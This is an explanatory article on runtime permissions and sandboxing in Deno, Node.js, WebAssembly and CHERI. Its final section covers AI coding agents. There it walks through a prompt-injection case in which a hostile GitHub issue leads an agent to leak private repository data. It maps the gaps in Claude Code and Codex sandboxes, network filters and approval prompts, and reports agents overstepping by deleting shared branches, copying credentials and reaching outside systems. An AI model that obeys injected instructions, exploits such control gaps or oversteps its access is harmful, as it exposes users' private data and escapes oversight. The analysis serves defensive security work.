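Deno also warns users to treat `--allow-run` and `--allow-ffi` as equivalent to granting every permission. Deno's checks apply only to JavaScript code, so a program that Deno starts runs with the user's normal access, and a native library can call the operating system directly.

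### Shadow permissions

AlHamdan and Staicu tested Deno's security claims in *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They searched ten years of research for known Node.js security problems and tried to reproduce each one in Deno.

Deno had fewer weaknesses than Node.js. It did not run package scripts during installation, a common route for attacks on Node.js users, and it was written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. But an attacker could still supply text that made a program's pattern-matching take an extremely long time, and packages could still alter some of JavaScript's shared built-in objects. Deno's permissions do not prevent either problem, because neither requires access to a file or the network.

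The more serious findings concerned the permissions themselves. AlHamdan and Staicu use the term "shadow permission" for one that a user grants unknowingly by granting another. They found several, in addition to those that Deno had already documented:

| Broad grant | What else it allowed | Why | Already documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Usually everything the user can do | Code can change a script or program that later runs outside Deno | No |
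| Reading files | Access to environment variables and system information | The operating system also presents this information as files | No |
| Starting programs | Everything the user can do | The new program runs outside Deno's sandbox | Yes |
| Loading native libraries | Everything the user can do | Native code does not need Deno's functions | Yes |

Code can have more authority than its recorded permissions indicate. Deno can correctly refuse a program's direct request for an environment variable but still let it read the same variable from a file. Vulners' 2024 vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-34346*, confirms the problem for some system files. It adds that Deno's documentation had not warned users about the consequences of granting access to the whole file system.

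### Imports and symbolic links

Deno programs can import code directly from a web address. In the versions that AlHamdan and Staicu studied, Deno loaded a program's fixed imports without checking its network permissions. Web addresses can carry data, so a request for code can also send information. At the least, the server's owner could tell that someone had started the program. AlHamdan and Staicu showed that malicious code with only file permissions could use these unchecked imports to send a private file to an outside server.

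They also found a way around narrow file permissions using symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another file or folder. Deno treated anything a program could reach through a link inside an allowed folder as if it were in that folder. If an attacker supplied the folder along with the program, a link in it could give the program access to the rest of the disk. A user who had granted access to only that folder would have had no obvious reason for concern.

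AlHamdan and Staicu reported the import problem and the shadow permissions to Deno's developers in early 2023. After a friendly exchange, the developers stopped replying. Later that year the researchers went to Snyk, which reproduced the flaws and issued two advisories, rating the link flaw high severity and the import flaw moderate. Deno's developers then promised to restrict imports in version 2.0.

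### What 5,400 packages asked for

Narrow permissions would prevent most shadow permissions, so it matters whether people use them. On 25 November 2022, AlHamdan and Staicu collected 5,400 packages from deno.land, which was Deno's main registry at the time, and searched each package's instructions for permission flags.

Only 1,123 packages documented the permissions they needed, and just 53 of those used narrow ones. Another 33 had instructions to grant everything. AlHamdan and Staicu blame the command line, where a precise policy could need tens or hundreds of entries. They counted what package authors recommended, and users may have run the packages with different flags.

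The researchers also searched the packages' code for functions that needed permission:

| Permission | Packages whose own code used it | Packages that used it when dependencies were included |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | 1,491 | 2,743 |
| Write files | 1,031 | 2,729 |
| Start other programs | 532 | 2,713 |
| Use the network | 237 | 2,714 |

Dependencies made a large difference, especially for the network. But the figures in the right-hand column probably overstate what programs needed, because a package may import a large library and use only a small part of it. The four totals are also very close, which suggests that many packages shared a few large dependencies.

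The package `open` shows why users have trouble choosing narrow permissions. It opens web addresses in a browser, so a user might reasonably guess that it needs permission to start another program. That was enough on Windows, but on Linux `open` also had to read files, because one of its dependencies checked whether it was running on Linux inside Windows. This was in the dependency's documentation but not in `open`'s.

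### What later versions of Deno changed

Several of these findings no longer describe Deno accurately:

| In the study | In current versions |
|---|---|
| Fixed imports could contact any server | Deno allows seven hosts by default, and users can choose others with `--allow-import` |
| Programs could import code over unencrypted connections | Web imports must use HTTPS |
| Links could lead to sensitive system files | Links to certain Linux system folders need extra permission |
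| Links could lead out of an allowed folder | Existing links still can, but creating one needs broad read and write access |
| Users had to enter permissions for every run | A project's configuration file can store them |

Deno replaced the study's eighth permission, for high-resolution timing, with the one for imports. Its security guide still describes the initial imports as unrestricted, but its permissions reference describes them as limited to the list of hosts.

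Deno's default list of hosts that programs may import code from makes it harder to send stolen data to an attacker's server, but does little to ensure that the code comes from someone trustworthy. The list includes hosts that serve files from GitHub, where anyone can publish, and Deno also lets programs import any npm package.

The most serious shadow permission also remains. According to the reference, `--allow-write` without a path allows all writes to the file system, so a program with that permission can presumably still change a script that the user's shell will run later.

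### Ten Node.js bypasses in seven months

Node.js disclosed at least ten ways around its permissions between January and July 2026. The following five had different causes:

| Cause | Vulnerability | What restricted code could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic links | CVE-2025-55130 | Read and write files outside the allowed folder | High |
| Unchecked local sockets | CVE-2026-21636 | Connect to other programs on the machine without network permission | Medium |
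| A function without a check | CVE-2026-21715 | Discover which files exist outside the allowed folders | Low |
| Faulty path check for diagnostic reports | CVE-2026-48617 | Bypass file restrictions through the reporting feature | Low |
| Incorrect matching of allowed paths | CVE-2026-58043 | Read and write files that the user had not listed | High |

Node.js's *Tuesday, January 13, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists the January flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2025-55130* confirms that the link flaw affected versions 20, 22, 24 and 25. A local socket lets programs on the same machine exchange data, and some of them may have more access than the restricted program. Node.js's network permission was still experimental when researchers found the socket flaw.

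Node.js's *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) describes a file function that lacked a permission check, although all comparable functions had one. The function could reveal the names and locations of files, which can be useful to an attacker, but not their contents.

In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-48617* (2026) recorded the diagnostic-report flaw, which affected every supported version of Node.js. These reports help developers understand crashes, and the feature has to write files to produce them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48617* points out that the flaw mattered only to people who had turned permissions on, since other Node.js programs can already write files freely.

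The path-matching flaw, from Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), resulted from the way Node.js stores its list of allowed files. To search the list quickly, it keeps paths in a tree and stores any shared beginning only once:

```
/work/le ───> tter.txt      allowed
         ───> xicon.txt     allowed
```

Here the user has allowed `letter.txt` and `lexicon.txt`. The shared beginning of their paths, `/work/le`, is only part of the tree and should not grant access to anything. HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-58043* (2026) reports that Node.js mistakenly marked such shared beginnings as allowed too. A user could therefore create the problem by listing individual files, as security advice recommends.

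Six of the ten bypasses were rated low severity, and the advisories report no attacks that used them. But the two rated high defeated the main purpose of the file permissions. Node.js also treats these flaws more seriously than its "seat belt" description might suggest. Its January advisory says the link flaw breaks "expected isolation guarantees", although the Node.js documentation offers no guarantees against malicious code.

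### Why similar flaws keep appearing

Some mistakes came back after Node.js had fixed them. In January, restricted code could connect to a local socket, and in March it could create one and wait for other programs to connect. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-48936* describes another flaw of this kind in Node.js 26. In July, the reporting feature needed another fix, and Node.js disclosed that its tracing feature, which records a program's activity, could write files outside the allowed folders.

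Node.js has many functions that can affect a file, and each one must check permissions. Many of these functions come in two versions that differ only in how they return the result. When the Node.js project fixed a flaw in 2024 that let code change a file's access settings, it added the check to one version but missed the other. The project disclosed the omission in March 2026. Java's library had the same weakness.

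Path checks can also fail because the runtime compares the text of a path with the user's list, but the operating system decides which file the path refers to. If the two interpret the path differently, the runtime can approve one file and the operating system can open another. The file that a path refers to may also change between the check and the opening. The Node.js documentation still warns that links can lead outside the allowed paths, and tells users to make sure that allowed folders contain no relative links, whose targets depend on where the link is.

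The names of other resources have the same problem. AlHamdan and Staicu point out that the owner of a web domain can make it refer to a different machine, including one on the user's private network. Likewise, a permission to run a program by name may apply to the wrong program if an attacker can put another program with the same name where the system looks first.

Some environment variables make a program load extra code when it starts, so a Deno script allowed to run one harmless program could have used them to run almost anything. Deno now refuses to start a program with those variables unless the user has granted the broad form of `--allow-run`.

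In an object-capability design, the spell-checker receives an open file object, so there is no path to misinterpret. Node.js permissions depend on paths, so they handle open files poorly. Node.js blocks some operations on open files because it has no path to check, but other operations bypass its permissions. A program that gives up permission to read a folder can keep using any file it has already opened there, much as an old Java applet could keep using an open stream.

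### Would permissions have stopped the npm attacks of 2025?

In September 2025, attackers compromised two groups of popular npm packages. One group included `@ctrl/tinycolor` and more than 40 others. The other included `debug` and `chalk` and had billions of weekly downloads in total. In a post that month, Deno argues that its restrictions would have helped protect users. Deno's developers have an interest in that conclusion, but most of their argument follows from how the flags work.

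According to Deno, the `tinycolor` attack probably began with an installation script. The malicious code searched users' files for access keys and sent them to a server. Deno could have interrupted such an attack at several points:

| What the malicious package tries to do | Would Deno stop it? |
|---|---|
| Run a script during installation | Yes, unless the user has allowed that package's scripts |
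| Search the user's files for keys | Yes, unless the program may read those files |
| Take keys from environment variables | Yes, unless the program may read those variables |
| Send the keys to the attacker's server | Yes, unless the program has broad network access or permission for that server |
| Misuse files and servers that the program needs | No |

The defaults matter most here. npm ran installation scripts automatically, while Deno's users had to allow them for each package. Deno's default would have protected people who had never thought about permissions, but not those who allowed the script, because Deno runs installation scripts as separate programs outside its sandbox.

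How much the other protections help depends on what access the application needs. If a spell-checker can only read two files, a malicious package inside it can steal almost nothing and can't send it anywhere. A web server may need a database password, several folders and connections to many hosts, so a malicious package inside it already has most of the access it needs.

Deno's post does not explain what the malicious code in `debug` and `chalk` did. Developers often include npm packages in web pages, and Deno's flags on the server don't restrict code in a visitor's browser. The case for the flags is therefore clearer with `tinycolor`.

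Node.js's permissions might also have blocked some of the theft, despite the warning about malicious code, because an attacker who expects an unrestricted program may not include a bypass. But attackers could add one if the `--permission` flag became common, and turning it on for an application does not restrict scripts that npm has already run while installing the application's packages.

Some developers already rely on Deno to contain untrusted code. According to Deno, LM Studio, an application for running language models on a personal computer, uses it to execute JavaScript that the models write. Such scripts often need few permissions, and they suit Deno better than a large web server does.

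### Adding limits in the operating system

Many programs need to start other programs, and Deno's permissions do not restrict what those other programs do. A photo application might use a separate tool to resize pictures. Even if the user allows the application to run only that tool, a flaw in the tool could expose every file the user can read.

AlHamdan and Staicu describe a research system called Cage4Deno, which Abbadini and colleagues built to address this problem. It extends Deno's permissions with limits on the programs that Deno starts, so the resizing tool could have access only to the pictures. The Linux kernel enforces these limits through Landlock, which lets a process restrict its own access and that of the programs it starts, and eBPF, which lets developers add small, checked programs to the kernel.

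A compiled program must go through the kernel to open a file, so kernel limits apply even if the program never calls Deno's functions. NatiSand, a related system, adds operating-system limits for native libraries as well as separate programs.

Native libraries are harder to contain because they share the runtime's memory. The kernel can stop a library from opening Ana's bank file, but if the editor already has that file's contents in memory, the library may be able to read them there. Running the library in a separate process would prevent this.

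Deno enforces its own permissions without depending on the operating system, so the same flags work on Windows, macOS and Linux. Cage4Deno loses this portability because it uses these kernel features, which tie it to Linux. The kernel's limits also apply to a whole process, as a container's do, so they cannot treat a plug-in differently from the editor it runs inside.

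## How does WebAssembly limit a program's authority?

Deno's permissions cannot restrict native libraries, but WebAssembly makes compiled code easier to contain. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust, Go and other languages. A runtime checks the instructions and generates the machine code itself, so an editor can run a spell-checker written in C inside its own process without giving it access to the editor's memory.

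### Linear memory and imports

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, which normally has its own linear memory, a block of bytes with addresses that start at zero. If the block is *L* bytes long, an instruction that reads *n* bytes at address *a* succeeds only if

*a* + *n* ≤ *L*

A module with 65,536 bytes of memory can read four bytes at address 65,532 but not at 65,533, because the last byte would fall outside its memory. If an access fails this bounds check, the runtime stops the module. According to WebAssembly's *Security*, the runtime must compute addresses without wrapping, so a very large address cannot turn into a small one that passes the check.

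The editor's data lies outside the block, so the module has no address for it. The module's own code and its record of where each function should return also lie outside, so a buffer overflow cannot overwrite them.

WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. A module can call only its own functions and those it imports, and it must declare every import before it runs:

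```
module speller
  import log(address, length)
  export check(address, length)
  memory 65,536 bytes
```

The host, here the editor, controls what each import provides. It could connect `log` to a real log file or to a function that discards the messages. A module with no imports can only compute. This design satisfies the object-capability rule against ambient authority, and the imports serve as the module's first references. A module can still run forever unless the host sets a limit.

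### The spell-checker's two handles

The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of imports for files, clocks, random numbers and network connections. In its first version, the host opens directories before the module starts and gives the module a numbered handle for each. With Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, Ana could start the spell-checker like this:

```
wasmtime run --dir /home/ana/letters --dir /editor/dictionaries speller.wasm

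Speller ── handle 3 ──> /home/ana/letters
        ── handle 4 ──> /editor/dictionaries
```

Handles 0 to 2 are for ordinary input and output. To open a file, the module supplies a handle and a path relative to it:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Handle 3, `letter.txt` | Opens the letter |
| Handle 3, `/home/ana/bank.txt` | Refused, because the path is absolute |
| Handle 3, `../bank.txt` | Refused, because the path leaves the folder |
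| Handle 3, `../letters/letter.txt` | Refused, although the path ends inside the folder |
| Handle 3, a link to `/home/ana` | Refused when the module tries to follow it |

The fourth request would do no direct harm, but its success would reveal that a folder outside the sandbox exists.

Node.js and Deno compare a path with a list and then pass it to the operating system, which interprets it again. WASI's path resolution rules describe a way to check and open the path together. The runtime opens one part of the path at a time, starting from the handle. If a part is a link, it reads the target and follows that in the same way. For `..`, it returns to the folder it opened one step earlier, or refuses the request if there is none. The method is meant to work even while other programs rename or move files.

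Each of these grants covers a whole folder, which is more than the task requires. The spell-checker can read Ana's other letters, and it can change them unless the host makes the folder read-only, as the plug-in software in Docs.rs' *sen-plugin-host 0.8.1* does.

### Typed resources between components

WASI's later versions use the component model, which lets programs written in different languages call one another without sharing memory. A component declares its imports and exports in an interface language called WIT. In simplified form, the spell-checker's interface could be:

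```
check: func(document:   borrow<descriptor>,
            dictionary: borrow<descriptor>) -> list<u32>
```

A `descriptor` is a resource type for an open file or folder. The editor can now pass two open files, much as it did in the object-capability version, and get back the positions of misspelt words. The runtime keeps the table that maps each handle to its resource. According to WASI's design principles, a component can get a handle only if another component or the host passes it one.

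The word `borrow` means that the spell-checker must give up the handle before the call returns. It can keep any text it has copied, but not its access to the letter. Streams, however, which carry data piece by piece, change owners when one component passes them to another, so the sender loses them, according to *WASI 0.3*, an announcement by the Bytecode Alliance, the group that maintains Wasmtime.

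WebAssembly isolates components from each other, but not the objects inside a component. If the spell-checker includes a word-splitting library in the same component, both share one memory and one set of handles, and the library can use handle 3 just by supplying its number. A developer who distrusts the library has to put it in a separate component.

Network access has also become less like an object capability. In WASI 0.2, a call that opened a connection had to include a network handle, as the Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* shows. Version 0.3 removed the handle, and the host now grants network access to the whole component. The host can still refuse, but if it grants access, any code in the component can use it.

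### File descriptors as capabilities

WASI's file rules follow those of CloudABI, an earlier system interface, and resemble those of Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) designed for the FreeBSD operating system. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that refers to an entry in a table only the kernel can change. A program can pass a descriptor to another process but cannot forge one. Unix descriptors were therefore already close to capabilities, but programs could also open files by name.

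Once a process enters Capsicum's capability mode, neither it nor any process it starts can leave the mode or look up files by their global names. These processes can still open files beneath a folder for which they hold a descriptor.

Descriptors also gave programs too much authority, since even a read-only descriptor let a program change a file's access settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights it grants. A program can make a copy with fewer rights, but not with more.

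Java had to repeat its permission checks in over 1,000 library methods. Watson and colleagues put Capsicum's check in the one kernel function that converts a descriptor number into a file. They also made each caller of that function state the rights it needed, so the compiler would report any place they had missed.

"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" describes sandboxing tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, by adding about ten lines of code. Sandboxing the Chromium browser took about 100 lines, whereas one of its existing sandboxes had taken 22,000. Capsicum restricts whole processes, while WASI applies similar rules to a module inside a process.

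### WASI in 2026

The group that develops WASI released version 0.3 on 11 June 2026, about seven months later than WASI's *Roadmap* projected. WASI's *Releases* lists two implementations that support it. Wasmtime runs 0.3 components by default from version 46, and jco, which runs components in JavaScript environments, has experimental support for 0.3 in Node.js. Most other development tools still target 0.2, and more runtimes support 0.1 than either later version.

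WASI's *Introduction* also lists WAMR, WasmEdge, wazero, Wasmer, wasmi, wasm3 and pywasm as runtimes that support WASI in some form. Version 1.0 has no date because the developers have not yet defined the final stages of standardization.

Runtimes that support WASI may not offer equal protection. In September 2024, wazero contributor ncruces pointed out in *Implement proper path resolution* that the runtime's documentation warned that its file access was not properly sandboxed. Abbadini and Facchinetti note in *Enhancing the security of WebAssembly runtimes using Linux Security Modules* that runtimes handle unusual cases differently. They propose having Linux enforce the file rules through Landlock, which would also make it possible to grant access to single files. Their preliminary tests found about 1% overhead.

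### Broad grants, memory errors and faulty runtimes

A user who starts a module with `--dir /` gives it a handle for the root directory. Every file on the machine is under that directory, so the path rules exclude nothing. As with Deno's broad flags, users are most tempted to do this when a program keeps failing because it lacks access to some file.

WebAssembly also doesn't prevent C's memory errors inside the module. The runtime checks that an address lies within linear memory, but not that it belongs to the right variable. If Ana opens a letter written to exploit a bug in the spell-checker, text that overruns one buffer can overwrite the data beside it. The attacker might then make the module run another of its functions and misuse both of its handles. Bank.txt remains inaccessible if no handle covers it.

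The host's functions can also fail. GitHub's *Symlink bypasses filesystem sandbox* (2024) describes a flaw in Wasmer through which a module could follow a symbolic link in a permitted folder to files outside it. The module used a permitted function, but the function did not apply the path rules correctly.

A mistake in the compiler is more dangerous, because the machine code it produces has to enforce the memory limit. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. Wasmtime's developers and their collaborators had found 11 of them in three weeks with tools based on language models. Six of the 11 were in Wasmtime's two compilers, including both critical ones, which could let a module escape the sandbox. Three others involved text passed between components. The developers had written individual tests with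 both valid and invalid text, but their fuzzing, which automatically tries many generated inputs, covered only valid text.

One critical flaw was in the Cranelift compiler. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971* explains that the compiled code could calculate an address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access, and get different results. A module could therefore pass the check with one address and then read or write another, anywhere in the host's memory. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the flaw affected only 64-bit memories on ARM processors, and only when the host had turned off certain default protections.

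Researchers had formally verified the part of Cranelift that contained the mistake, but nobody had updated their mathematical model for the version that introduced it. Once the developers updated the model, verification found the same bug. The sudden rise in reported flaws is due more to people searching harder than to a decline in Wasmtime's quality, so the low count in earlier years is weaker evidence of security.

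### Why code can read memory it cannot name

Even a runtime without such bugs may fail to keep data secret. Processors are much faster than memory, so a processor waiting for a value often predicts what comes next and continues working, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results.

A processor may predict that an address will pass a bounds check and read from it before the check has finished. If the check then fails, the processor discards the work and the program never receives the value. But the discarded work may have copied data into the cache, a small store of recently used memory, and which data it copied can depend on the secret value. Cached data is faster to read, so the program can work out the secret by timing its own reads. This class of attack is called *Spectre*, after *Spectre Attacks* (2018), which reported vulnerable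 processors from Intel, AMD and ARM.

Memory safety controls the results that a program receives, but it doesn't control the work that a processor does speculatively and then discards. A spell-checker using Spectre could not change the editor's memory or open a file, but it might read bank details, a password or an access token that the editor already had in memory. Where a secret number serves as a capability, as in E's references between machines, a program can steal the authority by reading the number.

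Google's developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, tried to solve the problem in software but concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that these flaws "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* therefore advises developers to assume that any active code, including WebAssembly, can read everything in its process. Making clocks less precise would only slow attackers, and web pages have too many ways to measure time. Chrome instead puts different sites in different processes, which uses about 10% more memory by a conservative estimate.

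WASI's *Security* describes WASI's sandboxing as stronger than typical process isolation. This is reasonable if it refers to default access, since an ordinary process starts with access to its user's files and a WASI module starts with access to none. However, Chrome's developers concluded that process isolation is stronger for keeping secrets in memory. Some Spectre attacks cross process boundaries, but operating systems and processor makers can add protections there.

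### Thousands of customers in one process

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly close to their users, cannot easily use separate processes as Chrome does. It needs to hold thousands of customers' programs on each machine, and many of them run for less than a millisecond at a time. Cloudflare's *Security model* estimates that a process for each customer could take ten times as much processor time. V8 instead gives each program an isolate, a separate JavaScript heap within a shared process.

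Cloudflare tries to make Spectre attacks too slow to be useful. The clock a program reads does not advance while the program computes, and programs cannot start threads that they could use as clocks. Cloudflare keeps free customers apart from its large business customers and restarts the runtime every day, which changes where everything is in memory. After *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) demonstrated an attack on Workers, Cloudflare also began to monitor processor activity and move suspicious programs into their own processes.

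These defences proved insufficient. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used one program to steal a login token from another on Cloudflare's live service, controlling all the programs involved. They obtained the time from another computer and amplified the timing differences until network delays no longer hid them. The attack read up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, compared with 120 bits an hour in 2021. At that top speed, reading a 500-character token of 4,000 bits takes under six minutes. At the 2021 rate it would take 33 hours, which is longer than the time between restarts.

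According to Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, two weaknesses had let the attack escape detection. The monitor isolated a program only after its current run had ended, and a run could last for hours. Network traffic also diluted the signs of an attack in the monitor's measurements. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its security page still carries the outdated statement that the company has been unable to develop a remote timing attack that works in production.

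Cloudflare has since changed the monitor to handle long runs and has adopted V8's memory sandbox, which removes many of the raw pointers that the attack used. In September 2025 it began using Memory Protection Keys, a processor feature that locks each program's heap against other programs in the same process. This blocks the direct read between customers, but Schwarzl and Pedersen do not consider it a complete defense against Spectre. Intel's processors have 16 keys and one process may hold thousands of programs, so some programs presumably share a key.

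### Capabilities in the processor

CHERI, developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor itself. An ordinary pointer is just a number, but a CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the memory it covers and permissions such as read-only, and a hidden tag marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and will not use the pointer again. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but cannot widen them.

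CHERI would catch many errors in the C spell-checker that WebAssembly allows, because it can stop a runaway write at the end of the buffer rather than at the end of the module's memory. CHERI's pointers can also separate libraries within a process, so the word-splitter would not automatically have access to the spell-checker's data.

CHERI's pointers control access only to memory, so an operating system or runtime still has to decide which files and network connections the spell-checker receives. A trusted library can still misuse a pointer it legitimately holds. CHERI also doesn't remove the Spectre problem by itself, because some chip designs could still leak data during speculative execution. Developers need new processors to use CHERI and usually have to recompile their programs, whereas WebAssembly runs on existing machines.

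## How well do prompts and allowlists limit an AI agent?

A user can list the files that a WebAssembly spell-checker needs before running it, because its job never changes. An AI agent is harder to restrict because it chooses its actions as it runs. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as functions that read files, run commands or fetch web pages. The program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with a tool call. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which replies with another call or a final answer.

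Each step an agent takes can depend on anything it has read. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that leads it to follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the user's request, files and web pages all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to process.

### A hostile bug report

Suppose Ana develops the spell-checker and keeps its code in a public GitHub repository. She keeps her customers' details in a private repository under the same account. Anyone can report a problem with the spell-checker by filing an issue, and Ana asks her agent to summarise the latest one.

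A stranger wrote that issue and included instructions for the agent. If the model follows them, the agent uses Ana's credentials to read the private repository and publishes what it finds in the public one:

```
Stranger ───> Issue ───> Ana's agent ───> Private repository   (reads)
                                     ───> Public repository    (writes)
```

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a prompt injection attack on an agent connected to GitHub through a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack did not need a bug in the server. The agent could read private data because it worked under the user's account. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the problem by checking each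 action, but that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow".

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Ana's agent had all three, although it only needed to read one public issue. If its credential had covered only the public repository, it could not have leaked the customers' details, even if the model had followed every malicious instruction.

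### A confused deputy, up to a point

The attack closely resembles what happened to Hardy's compiler:

| | Hardy's compiler | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the misleading input? | A user, who names the billing file | A stranger, who writes the issue |
| Whose authority does the program use? | Its own license to write in SYSX | Ana's |
| What does the system check? | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether Ana's account may read and write there |
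| What goes wrong? | The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent publishes private data |

But Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to agents. The compiler always made the same two kinds of write, so its programmer could assign a capability to each. Nobody specifies an agent's actions in advance. If Ana's agent held a separate capability for each repository, the stranger's text could still lead it to use both. Separate capabilities would help only if Ana, or software acting for her, withheld the one the task did not need.

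An agent can also misuse its authority when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | After a login error, the agent searches settings files for other access keys |
| Honest mistake | The agent treats a shared resource as a test copy |
| Prompt injection | Text on a web page redirects the agent |
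| Misalignment | The agent pursues a goal of its own |

Anthropic's internal log lists an agent that deleted branches of a shared repository after misreading an instruction and another that copied an engineer's GitHub key to a computing cluster, though the company said it was not seeing misalignment in practice. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached outside systems from test environments, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure by Anthropic.

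The confused deputy problem does not cover overeagerness or honest mistakes, because in those cases the agent is trying to serve the person whose authority it uses. If Ana's agent deletes the wrong branch, checking on whose behalf it acted would not catch the mistake, because Ana is allowed to delete her own branches. Giving the agent less authority would still limit the damage.

### What the controls check

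Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which read a programmer's project, edit its files and run commands. They normally start with the programmer's own account, so their ambient authority is whatever that account can do. In late 2026 both products offer several ways to reduce it:

| Control | What it checks | What authority remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Whether the user agrees to an action | Everything the approved action can do |
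| Command rule | The text of a command | Everything the program can do once it runs |
| Path rule | The file that a request names | Files that other programs open themselves |
| Operating-system sandbox | What a running command tries to access | All permitted files and hosts, and any tool outside the sandbox |
| Network filter | The host that a program wants to contact | Sending any data to a permitted host |
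| Automatic approver | Whether an action seems safe and authorised | Everything the action can do, if the approver is wrong |

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands or making most edits. Users can write rules that allow an action, block it or always require approval, and a rule that blocks an action overrides the other two kinds. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces these rules rather than the model, so text that misleads the model cannot change them.

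Claude Code's path rules avoid one mistake that Deno and Node.js made with symbolic links. The agent can access a file through a link only if the rules permit both the link and the file. But the rules cover only the agent's own file tools and commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`. They do not apply to a Python script that opens a file itself.

An operating-system sandbox does restrict that script, because the kernel checks each attempt to open a file. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex starts inherit the sandbox's limits. Under the default settings, commands can change files only in the project and temporary folders, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says they have no network access.

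Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can write only to certain folders but can still read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and access keys, according to Anthropic. Users have to list the credentials they want to protect.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's file and web tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers on the user's machine. If Ana's agent reached GitHub through such a server, the sandbox would not have protected her from the hostile issue. Codex can ask for approval when an MCP tool has side effects, but it relies on the tool's own description to identify them.

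When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. In manual mode, this normally requires the user's approval, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. A rule written to avoid prompts can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off.

Both sandboxes stop commands from changing certain files inside the project, including the agent's own settings. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit those files could give itself more permissions or arrange for code to run outside the sandbox. Deno's broad write permission had the same weakness.

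Network filters limit where a program can send what it has read. Claude Code sends traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a program that checks each host's name against a list. By default, the proxy does not look inside encrypted connections, and some programs can disguise which host they are contacting. Anthropic also warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can give data a way out. In Ana's case, data could reach the stranger this way because the stranger has access to GitHub too.

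Codex users who turn on network access can restrict it to chosen hosts, but they must turn on this filter separately. Without it, commands can contact any server. OpenAI uses stricter settings for its own staff, according to *Running Codex safely*, allowing expected hosts, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

Another option is to keep secrets away from the agent. The cloud version of Codex can use configured secrets while it sets up a project, then removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of an access key, which the proxy replaces with the real key when the command contacts an approved host. The command can use the key there but cannot copy it, much as code can pass on a sealed box without seeing inside. The command can still do anything on that host that the key allows.

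### What people do with permission requests

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and researchers studied whether Android users did long before coding agents existed. At first, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

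In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks. Participants accepted 84% of requests and said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. Their decisions often depended on whether they expected the app to need the permission, which suggests that the timing of requests helped some people judge them.

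A user's answer to a permission prompt may not suit every later use. Someone who lets an app see their location while they look at a map might object when it checks again in the background. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people and built software that accounted for such changes in context. It correctly predicted 96.8% of their decisions and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only on first use.

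Coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users refuse more often when they have a whole proposal to consider, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

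Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead:

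| Who blocked the command? | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both | 137 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Neither | 110 |

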